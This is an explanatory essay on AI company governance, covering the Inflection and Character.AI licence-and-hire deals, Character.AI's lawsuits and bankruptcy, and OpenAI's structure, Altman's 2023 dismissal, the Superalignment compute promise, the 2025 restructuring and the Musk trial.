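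Such a deal may only return investors' money, or it may earn them a large profit. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, an AI startup that had been worth $1 billion a year earlier. Adept's investors got their money back, but only with the help of the company's remaining cash. Character.AI's investors did far better. The staff who remained had less reason to be pleased. Days after the founders left, about 100 employees grilled Perella about the company's future at a retreat in California, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* (2025).

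### Why Inflection's mission stayed behind

Inflection was a public benefit corporation, but only the people running it had to weigh its public purpose, and only while they ran it. Suleyman then resigned and joined Microsoft, an ordinary company whose charter contains no such purpose. He may have taken his convictions with him, but nobody could enforce them on Inflection's behalf.

Inflection's directors had to weigh its mission before they approved the licence, but they were in a weak position to refuse. Inflection was based in California, where the law voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. If the staff were going to leave anyway, a refusal would have cost the company the fee without keeping the team together. A director could sincerely conclude that taking Microsoft's money also served the public purpose better, since it would at least pay for whatever Inflection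 did next.

A challenge in court would also have been difficult. Under Delaware's rules, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to weigh the mission. A founder who negotiates his own new job while sitting on the board has a conflict of interest, which could remove some of the directors' legal protection. But if the fee goes to the investors, as it did at Character.AI, the shareholders who can sue have less reason to.

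Inflection could have written safety conditions into the licence, such as letting Microsoft use the models only after certain tests. Such a term would have bound Microsoft, which a charter could not do, but Inflection would have had to monitor a much larger firm and sue it over any breach. The term would also have lost its force quickly, because a licence covers technology that exists when the parties sign, and a buyer that has hired the researchers can have them build a new model without using the old one.

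DeepMind's 2014 agreement with Google had dealt with this problem differently, by attaching control to a technology the laboratory had not yet invented. In a licence-and-hire deal, the buyer gets both the people and the technology, leaving a company with a mission and very few people to carry it out.

### Character.AI after its founders left

Character.AI had released its app in 2022. Users could create their own chatbots or talk to versions of well-known figures such as Socrates, or stock types such as psychologists. Many users were teenagers. In October 2024, less than three months after the founders returned to Google, Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company, both founders and Google. She alleged that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide as a result of long and intimate exchanges with the chatbots. Other families then sued, as Dupré (2026) recounts in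 *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

The families' lawyers argued that Google shared the blame because Shazeer and De Freitas had developed the underlying technology there before they left to release it. Google maintained that it had played no part in designing or running the app. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026), so no court decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths, or whether a firm that hires a startup's founders can be held responsible for what they built.

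The lawsuits make Google's earlier caution look partly justified. Google had objected to the chatbot on general grounds of safety and fairness, and there is no sign that it foresaw teenagers becoming attached to invented characters. Despite its caution, Google rehired the two men at great expense about two years after their app launched.

The company introduced its firmest restriction in 2025, after its founders had left, when it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It called the change "more conservative than our peers" in a statement quoted by Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. By then it faced lawsuits, critical regulators and worried parents, so the restriction is better evidence for the effect of outside pressure than for the merits of hired managers. The company had also made the rule itself and could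 drop it.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, blaming high costs, possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relayed figures from a court declaration by Colin Adams, the chief executive. Computing cost $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, while total monthly revenue never rose above $5.3 million. The company cut costs by shrinking its staff and adapting freely available models instead of training its own, but in August 2026 it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, read the filings as an admission that the business was unsustainable even without the legal costs.

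The Google deal did little to cover those losses, though it didn't cause them. Google paid investors as if the company were worth $2.5 billion. If every shareholder received that price, about $200 million of the $2.7 billion would have remained, or roughly two years of losses at the 2026 rate. This estimate is crude because the full division of the money isn't public, but it is close to the 26 months the company lasted. The deal also bought out the venture investors, who might otherwise have put in more money to protect their stakes. OpenAI and Anthropic, which also spend heavily on computing, have survived by repeatedly raising new money.

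During the bankruptcy, attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to Character.AI's plan to auction users' conversations, which they said the company had promised never to sell. The auction was to include the chats of 2.1 million minors (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). A bankrupt company can ask the court to let it sell its assets free of earlier claims, so a buyer may not be bound by everything the seller promised.

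On 2 December the company announced two winning bids. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition would buy the app, the brand and the AI models for more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) put the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney, which had demanded in 2025 that Character.AI stop using its characters, would pay $20 million, mainly for a permanent licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The two bids total about 2% of the valuation at which Google had paid out the investors.

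Under the announced terms, the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The states' objections may have led to this, though *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) does not mention them. Adult users' chat histories will move with the app so that those users can keep using it, and the company denies that the deal is a sale of data. The buyer has said it will maintain Character.AI's safety and privacy standards, but for now this is an ordinary safety commitment that the buyer could later rewrite.

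The court could make it stronger by putting terms on child safety, age checks and privacy into the order approving the sale. The new owner would then need the court's permission to change them. In October a coalition of state attorneys general told the judge that any sale must address these issues, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The hearing is due on 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete both deals at the end of the month.

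Neither founder is involved in this. De Freitas was a research scientist at Google DeepMind in January 2026. Shazeer had become a co-leader of Gemini, but in June he left Google for the second time and went to OpenAI. Google had paid more than $2 billion to get him and part of his team back, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), and he stayed less than two years.

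## OpenAI from 2015 to 2023: a charity that needed investors

OpenAI began as an attempt to stop Google from building AGI first. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The two launched OpenAI as a charity that December with Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several other researchers. In 2019 the charity set up a company to raise money from investors. In November 2023 its board fired Altman, by then the chief executive, and took him back within five days.

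### Why the founders chose a charity

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the founders' emails, which became public through a lawsuit Musk filed against OpenAI in 2024 and OpenAI's replies to it. Each side had reasons to pick messages that helped its case, but the founders' emails from 2015 are still better evidence of their motives than their court testimony in 2026.

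In June 2015 Altman proposed that a foundation should own the technology and use it for the good of the world. A board of five would settle doubtful cases. Its members would be Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Altman thought that whoever ran the research team probably shouldn't sit on this board, though by 2019 he was both chief executive and a director. In November 2015 he proposed bylaws that would have required the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. DeepMind's Ethics Board had power only over AGI, so Altman's bylaws would have given directors a say much earlier.

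A charitable mission also helped OpenAI recruit. On launch day, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone large counteroffers. OpenAI raised its first researchers' salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked them to promise to ignore other offers. It still couldn't match the richest companies, one of which had verbally offered a recruit about $1.25 million a year. Musk was especially afraid of DeepMind. In February 2016 he wrote that its victory would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

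Musk had doubts about the legal form and would have preferred an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it. He also thought the $100 million his colleagues planned to raise would look hopeless next to Google's spending. He urged them to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. Fortune (2024) reported that, by OpenAI's count, the charity raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else.

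### The fight over control in 2017

Donations soon fell far short of what the research needed. In June 2017 Sutskever reported that the smallest computing cluster a laboratory needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger, because researchers could now run one experiment on hundreds of chips at once. In July he asked to increase the number of graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, from 600 to 5,000. This would cost up to $18 million over the next year, and spending would have to grow exponentially after that. He thought AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware, but even $1 billion was several times what the charity ever raised from donors.

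The founders agreed that a for-profit company might be the answer. Brockman noted in July that Musk thought a nonprofit had been the right choice early on but might no longer be. On 11 August OpenAI's program beat top players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk called this "the triggering event" for the next step.

They then spent six weeks arguing about who would control the company. Musk wanted 50% to 60% of the shares, the job of chief executive and, at first, a majority of the board. According to OpenAI (2024), he said on one call that he didn't care about the shares personally but needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars. In mid-September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation to serve as the new OpenAI.

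Musk insisted that his control would be temporary. He would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold the other three seats. As new investors and independent directors joined, the board would grow to 12 or perhaps 16 members, leaving him with about a quarter of the votes. But he also proposed that nobody could join or leave the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, any two directors could have blocked a newcomer, so Musk's majority would have ended only when his own appointees allowed it.

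In late August, Brockman and Sutskever told Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, that Musk could have nearly full control for two or three years if he gave the company enough of his time. In return, they wanted an ironclad guarantee that power would then be spread more widely, whatever happened to them. Musk found this "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage them to start their own company.

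On 20 September they sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that Musk's terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want such control, but he had also demanded to be chief executive, a job he said he hated, so that everyone would know he was in charge. They feared he would change his mind once AGI was close. They thought it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could create an AI dictatorship, since OpenAI had been founded partly out of fear that Hassabis might create one. Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because they thought a company on the verge of AGI would matter more than any individual in it.

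The email's two writers were nearly as blunt about Altman. They said that they didn't understand why he wanted to be chief executive and that his stated reasons kept changing. They also admitted that the prospect of getting rich had kept them from raising the question of control sooner.

Musk ended the talks nine minutes later. He said he would give OpenAI no more money until the others committed to staying, because otherwise he would be a fool paying for them to create a startup. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

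Musk's lawsuit later depended on what he had understood at this point. He testified that he knew of the early for-profit discussions but that Altman had reassured him OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The emails partly support each side. They show that Musk considered a for-profit company acceptable if he controlled it, but also that Zilis told him two days after the talks collapsed that Altman was "great with keeping non-profit". Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman testified Musk wanted his control to pass to his children when he died. The jury ruled for OpenAI in May 2026.

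After the talks failed, the founders considered selling digital tokens to the public. Some of OpenAI's safety staff worried about the consequences, and Musk refused to support the idea. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He wanted to merge it with his car company, Tesla, whose profits could pay for the research. Sutskever told the court in 2026 that a Tesla merger "would kill a dream", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Musk left the board in February 2018. The remaining founders had kept him from controlling OpenAI, but they still had no way to pay for the computers.

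### How the capped-profit company worked

By March 2018 Altman was considering a scheme in which four or five large companies would invest in exchange for at most 50 times their money. In April OpenAI published a Charter, which declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. A year later OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company called OpenAI LP, with these rules:

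1. The company was a limited partnership, and the charity was its general partner, the partner that runs the business. Investors and employees were limited partners, who shared in the profits but did not choose the board.
2. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the Charter came first, even if this cost them their whole stake.
3. Each limited partner had a maximum return, agreed in advance. For the first round of investors it was 100 times what they had put in.
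4. Any profit above the maximum went to the charity.
5. Only a minority of the charity's directors could own a stake in the company. Those who did could not vote when the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

An investor who put $10 million into the first round would keep the first $1 billion the stake earned, and the charity would receive anything above that. TechCrunch used the same figures in 2019 to explain why some people doubted that the cap would make OpenAI much different from other startups. Later investors got less generous terms, which they negotiated individually. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* reports that Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits". The last column of the table assumes a cap of nine times the investment.

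| Earnings on a $10 million stake | Investor keeps, 100-fold cap | Charity receives, 100-fold cap | Charity receives, 9-fold cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing | $910 million |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | $2.91 billion |

Until their returns reached the cap, investors wanted profit as much as ordinary shareholders would. The cap would have mattered a great deal if OpenAI had earned a large share of the world's income, but in 2019 it gave nobody a reason to delay a dangerous model.

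Safety depended on the charity's control of the company. Few company boards have had as much formal power over their investors as the charity's board had. No investor, however large, could vote out its directors, and Altman told Musk in a 2022 text that the structure also "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety".

### What Microsoft got for its money

Microsoft became OpenAI's main investor. 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026) ("How did a CEO dismissed for 'lack of trust' return to the board?"), an account of Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, describes the two companies' early dealings. Several Microsoft executives favoured investing, but Gates was unimpressed by programs that played games and a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube. He wanted a research assistant that could read books and answer questions about them. OpenAI's researchers decided to train a larger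 successor to their language model GPT-2, partly to win him over, so Microsoft was influencing the research before it had invested.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and further deals in 2021 and 2023 brought the total to $13 billion. It also built supercomputers for OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra reported from the 2026 trial that Microsoft got in return an exclusive licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology, though OpenAI could sell its own. Microsoft was also due a share of the profits and payments for the use of its cloud. It could place 20 employees inside OpenAI and take part in major decisions that affected its commercial use of the technology.

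The original agreements gave Microsoft no rights to AGI. Like DeepMind's 2014 agreement with Google, this limit did not cover any technology that existed at the time. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring removed the limit.

Some staff were uneasy from the start. According to Hao's book, members of a team led by Dario Amodei, who later left to co-found Anthropic, thought Microsoft had received more access than Altman had described.

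David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that the charity had given up significant value in the 2023 deal without properly assessing what it got in return, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Musk's lawyers had paid him at least $300,000, and he was assuming facts that they still had to prove. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the charity's stake was worth about $200 billion. Neither argument bears directly on safety. The deals mattered for safety mainly because OpenAI now relied on one company for most of its computing power, and that company held a licence to its technology.

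### The case against Altman

By November 2023 the charity's board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The others were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. None of these three outsiders owned a stake in OpenAI. In March 2019 outsiders had held five of the eight seats, enough to outvote the staff, but with three of six they needed the vote of one insider for a majority.

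Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. At the other directors' request, he wrote a 52-page document accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Some of his material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) described screenshots and records of text messages that Murati had reportedly given Sutskever.

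Two of the complaints concerned safety and oversight. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Toner learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. McCauley told the court that the nonprofit structure could work only if managers kept the directors informed, and that the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them.

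Altman denied trying to deceive the board and blamed "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Two of his accusers, Sutskever and Murati, had a competing interest, since each had founded a rival company by the time they testified. Murati also called her own concerns "completely management related". The directors dismissed Altman because they had concluded that they couldn't judge the safety of any model if they couldn't rely on his account of it, not because they wanted to stop a particular dangerous model.

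### Five days in November

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. Sutskever told Altman on a video call the next day. The board said publicly that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work, but it gave no examples (OpenAI, 2023). The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reports that he quit that day and that three others followed, including the director of research.

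Microsoft had no warning. In a statement quoted by O'Brien (2023), it said it remained committed to Murati and her team. But within 24 hours it had done the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and much of OpenAI's staff, according to The American Bazaar. Meanwhile, the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and describing an "evil coup". Looking for an alternative, the directors met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was "not excited" by the idea.

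By Sunday Murati was trying to bring Altman back. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, and announced that it stood by its decision to fire Altman. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages over 14 hours that night. When Altman asked whether to send the directors a letter from the staff, Murati answered that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors didn't care if everyone quit as long as Altman had no hand in AGI.

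On Monday the staff threatened in a letter to resign and follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them all. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) ("Former OpenAI CTO recalls Altman's dismissal"). Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed too. The employees wrote that the board's conduct had undermined OpenAI's mission. They also had money at risk, because the 2019 structure had given staff a stake in the company's profits.

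Shear threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. The trial jury later saw texts in which Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, discussed who the new directors should be.

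### Weak powers or poor use of them

One explanation is that the directors never had much real power. They could dismiss a chief executive but could not make anyone work for his successor. Microsoft could offer the staff jobs, computers and a licence to the technology they had built, so they would have given up less by leaving than people normally do in a mass resignation. Nadella had boasted in an interview that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". He told the court that he was talking about the technology, and that Microsoft would still have had its position in AI if OpenAI had collapsed. That position was enough to make the staff's threat to leave credible. Musk had said in 2017 that the ability to leave was a great power, and he was right at least when hundreds of people could use it together.

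The behaviour of the two best-informed executives supports this explanation. Sutskever had written the case against Altman and Murati had contributed to it, yet both signed the letter. Sutskever said he had feared that the company "would be destroyed" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*). Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if Altman had not returned. Publishing the 52 pages might have won over other employees, but the facts in them had not stopped Murati and Sutskever from signing.

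One can also easily argue that the directors had adequate powers but used them badly. Their legal authority was clear, and Schizer testified that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing its mission. But they told Microsoft, their largest investor, nothing beforehand, and Nadella never got a clear explanation afterwards. He called the episode "amateur city". Shear, whom they had chosen as interim chief executive, couldn't get a satisfactory explanation either. Sutskever avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not at first know about Microsoft's plan to hire the staff. According to The Slop, he later criticised his colleagues for rushing, being inexperienced and relying on poor legal advice.

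The board's worst mistake was probably appointing Murati without making sure of her support. According to Toner, Murati didn't want to serve unless the board could make its decision look legitimate, and didn't see that her own support would do this. Toner said Murati had waited to find out who would win and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Microsoft had publicly backed Murati on the first day. If she had told the staff that her own complaints had helped bring about the dismissal, fewer of them might have seen it as a coup by outsiders.

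The directors had some excuse for their secrecy. They believed Altman resisted oversight and misled people, so they could reasonably expect him to organise against them if he heard of their plan. The more people they consulted, the more likely he was to find out. But secrecy only helped them until the news came out on Friday afternoon, and they had no persuasive account ready for the staff or Microsoft.

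The second explanation better fits the first two days, when Murati was in charge and Microsoft still publicly supported her. By Monday the first explanation had become true, because almost any decision except bringing Altman back would have left the board without most of the company. A better-prepared board might have succeeded in replacing him, but it would still have needed Microsoft's computers and the goodwill of people with a financial stake in growth. The board's power to cancel everyone's equity would have been even harder to use, because employees who lost their stakes could have taken the same jobs at Microsoft.

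The outcome also changed who held these powers. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, testified that she worried because the new directors did not have the same kind of safety experience as those they replaced.

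## OpenAI from 2024 to 2026: departures, restructuring and the Musk trial

The directors who took over after the November 2023 crisis inherited a pledge OpenAI had made that July to devote a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. By May 2024, OpenAI had disbanded the team at the centre of that research, and both of the team's leaders had resigned. OpenAI spent much of 2025 negotiating a new legal structure with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In May 2026, the company defeated Musk's lawsuit over its charitable mission because he had sued too late.

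### The promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. Alignment means making AI systems do what people intend, and the team had four years to find out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. OpenAI warned that such systems could cause human extinction and might arrive within the decade. It promised the effort a share of its computing power, "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

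The wording of the promise gave OpenAI a lot of discretion. "To date" tied the amount to the computing power the company had in July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI bought more chips. The promise included no schedule. OpenAI also committed the computing power to the problem rather than strictly to the new team, and expected other teams to contribute.

Even so, the team apparently got very little computing power. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six people familiar with the team's work who said it never received close to 20%. It had an ordinary budget that managers reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips in between. One of the six said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Four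 people who had worked on or closely with the team put its actual share at 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, according to an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*.

Those figures could fit the last of the three readings, but OpenAI disbanded the team before its first year was over. The company's growth doesn't explain the gap either, because its computing power would have had to grow tenfold in ten months for 2% of the total to equal the promised amount. According to the *New Yorker*, when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes the related claim that it kept the better hardware for work that made money. It did not respond to Kahn.

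Leike told the *New Yorker* that the promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool". Researchers may therefore have stayed because of a pledge that nobody could enforce. The pledge, worth perhaps more than a billion dollars, appeared in a blog post, with no contract and no way to measure whether it was kept.

The November crisis probably worsened the team's shortage of chips. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew more severe afterwards, though another said the team had faced it from the start. Sutskever, the only member of the team with enough influence to win an argument over chips, never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement.

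Sutskever's departure became public in May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI moved the remaining members of their team, which had numbered about 25, to other groups. In a farewell message quoted by Goldman (2024), Leike urged his former colleagues to "act with the gravitas appropriate for what you're doing". Daniel Kokotajlo, another safety researcher, had quit in April after losing trust in the company's leaders. Fortune (2024) listed eight more departures by August, including that of co-founder John Schulman.

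Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and replied that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They favoured rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was building over theoretical work on future ones. That preference was reasonable and might have justified changing the 2023 promise, but OpenAI didn't announce any change to it while the team existed.

The departures also exposed OpenAI's exit agreements. People who left had to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that the promise existed. If they refused to sign or broke the promise, they could lose profit shares they had already earned. Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it to take back anyone's stake, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". The company began rewriting its exit paperwork. Until then, the people best placed to report a broken safety promise would have risked losing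 much of their wealth by doing so.

### The bargain with two attorneys general

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end its charity's control of the business. The business would run itself as a public benefit corporation, and the charity would hire staff to fund work in health care, education and science. OpenAI wanted a simpler structure that would help it raise capital and keep employees.

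Two state attorneys general could challenge the plan. Kathy Jennings of Delaware supervises charities incorporated there, and Rob Bonta of California supervises those with assets in his state. Under Delaware law, Jennings represents the people a charity exists to help. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identified OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Jennings hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser to examine the plan.

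A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta in April 2025 to protect the charity's assets. In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI's lawyers accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions". By then, OpenAI had agreed to leave the charity in control. Jennings credited the change to pressure from her and Bonta.

The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. OpenAI replaced the capped-profit shares with ordinary stock and renamed the charity the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

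As general partner, the charity used to run the business itself. Its control now comes from a special class of stock, Class N, which alone carries the right to appoint the company's directors. California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement between Bonta and OpenAI, adds several protections:

- On safety and security issues, the company's directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest" apart from the mission.
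- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The company must sign a contract with the foundation that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and see the directors' papers.
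- The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or, with narrow exceptions, create other shares that vote on directors.
- The foundation must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors.

Jennings obtained nearly the same terms. Both officials also required a second foundation director to leave the company's board within a year. Under the California agreement, the company must report publicly on its mission every year, which Delaware law alone would not require.

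Unlike the 20% promise, these commitments are binding. OpenAI cannot end the California agreement without the attorney general's consent, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute. The agreement is also with a state government, whereas DeepMind's was with its future parent company.

Still, the agreement does not let the officials veto a change. After receiving notice of one, Bonta would have three weeks to talk OpenAI out of it or go to court. The agreement also lets the foundation's board decide whether to give up the foundation's Class N shares. If it did, the agreement would no longer guarantee the foundation's power to appoint directors or to block a sale or a new mission.

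### How much control the foundation kept

Critics compared OpenAI's old structure with both the first restructuring plan and the final one. The table is based on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by a former OpenAI employee and three advocates for AI safety.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's control | Managed the whole business | Only a minority shareholder's vote | Appoints directors and can block releases |
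| Mission ahead of profit | In all decisions | Not required | In safety and security decisions |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the charity | No special right | No special right |
| Charity's financial share | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises tenfold |

The mission therefore lost legal force in most of OpenAI's decisions. When directors set prices, choose products or lobby against a law, they may now balance the mission against shareholders' returns. The rule for safety decisions also depends on what counts as a safety decision. A director could reasonably treat denying chips to a research team as an ordinary budget decision, in which case the new rule would not have helped the Superalignment team. Not For Private Gain noted that a fuller September 2024 description of the committee's powers was still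 unpublished.

OpenAI also revised its agreement with Microsoft, which now has rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI (Microsoft, 2025). If OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, a panel of independent experts must confirm it. DeepMind's agreement had no accepted way to settle that question, but the panel's decision now mainly affects commercial terms such as Microsoft's share of revenue. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has authority over OpenAI and the companies it controls, which don't include Microsoft, so it's unclear whether the committee could stop Microsoft from releasing a model that OpenAI had held back. Microsoft did accept "appropriate safety guardrails" on its use of post-AGI models.

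The most serious doubt is that the two boards are made up of largely the same people. At the closing, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. They owe loyalty to the mission when they act for the foundation, but must usually consider shareholders as well when they act for the company. The attorneys general required annual training on the difference. But the foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors means little if its own directors would have to dismiss themselves. Kolter was the only foundation director without a seat on the company's board, so any other foundation director on his committee served on both.

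Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the foundation's control "illusory" in *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2025), because he saw no sign that the charity had ever made the business follow its values. This overlooks the charity board's attempt to do so in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, but the attempt failed and so does not support OpenAI's claim that the foundation is in control. Most of the directors who dismissed Altman have since left. The *New Yorker* reported that their successors' inquiry into the dismissal ended without a published report, which shocked many current and former employees.

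Shareholders also gained the power to remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any year. This power looks hard to use if the foundation objects. If votes match the stakes at closing, removing a director would then take Microsoft's 27% and about 84% of the votes held by shareholders other than Microsoft and the foundation. The foundation would also appoint the replacement.

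OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, made the opposite case in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), arguing that the foundation remained in control and now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The foundation planned to spend $25 billion, initially on curing diseases and on protecting society from AI's risks. Under the old structure, it would have received most of its money only after investors reached the caps on their returns, which might never have happened. Taylor also pointed out that the company and the foundation share the same mission.

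Whether $130 billion was a fair price depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps limited investors and employees to a combined total of *C*. If the company produced a total value of *V*, well above *C*, the charity would have kept *V* − *C*. It now gets 0.26*V*, so the old arrangement would have been better for it if *V* exceeded about 1.35 times *C*. OpenAI has not published *C*. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, Mowshowitz argued that a fair deal would have left the charity with more than half the shares, because it was giving up trillions of dollars if AGI went well. His argument is strong if there is even a modest chance of such profits, but weak if OpenAI becomes merely a very successful company.

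OpenAI answered that the foundation would get significant additional shares if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years. This would require growth of almost 17% a year from a starting value of about $500 billion. Not For Private Gain objected that the bonus gives the foundation, which must decide whether to stop a release, a reason to favour speed.

The 2025 agreement was much better for safety than OpenAI's first plan. It gives a small committee a clear legal power to stop a release, which Google's published rules do not give anyone outside the company's management. To use that power, part-time directors would have to overrule fellow directors at a company of thousands of people. An attorney general can ask a court to make them do their duty, but would have trouble proving that they had judged a technical risk in bad faith.

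### A verdict about dates

In August 2024, Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in federal court in California. He alleged that the founders had unjustly enriched themselves and broken a charitable trust, a legal duty to use his $38 million in donations for the charity's purpose. He later added Microsoft as a defendant, accusing it of helping them. He asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit company and send up to $150 billion to the foundation.

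The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. He also questioned Brockman about an old journal entry that called it "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit without Musk. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had supported a for-profit company as long as he could control it, and had sued only after starting a competitor, xAI. They also argued that his gifts had come without conditions, so there was no charitable trust to enforce.

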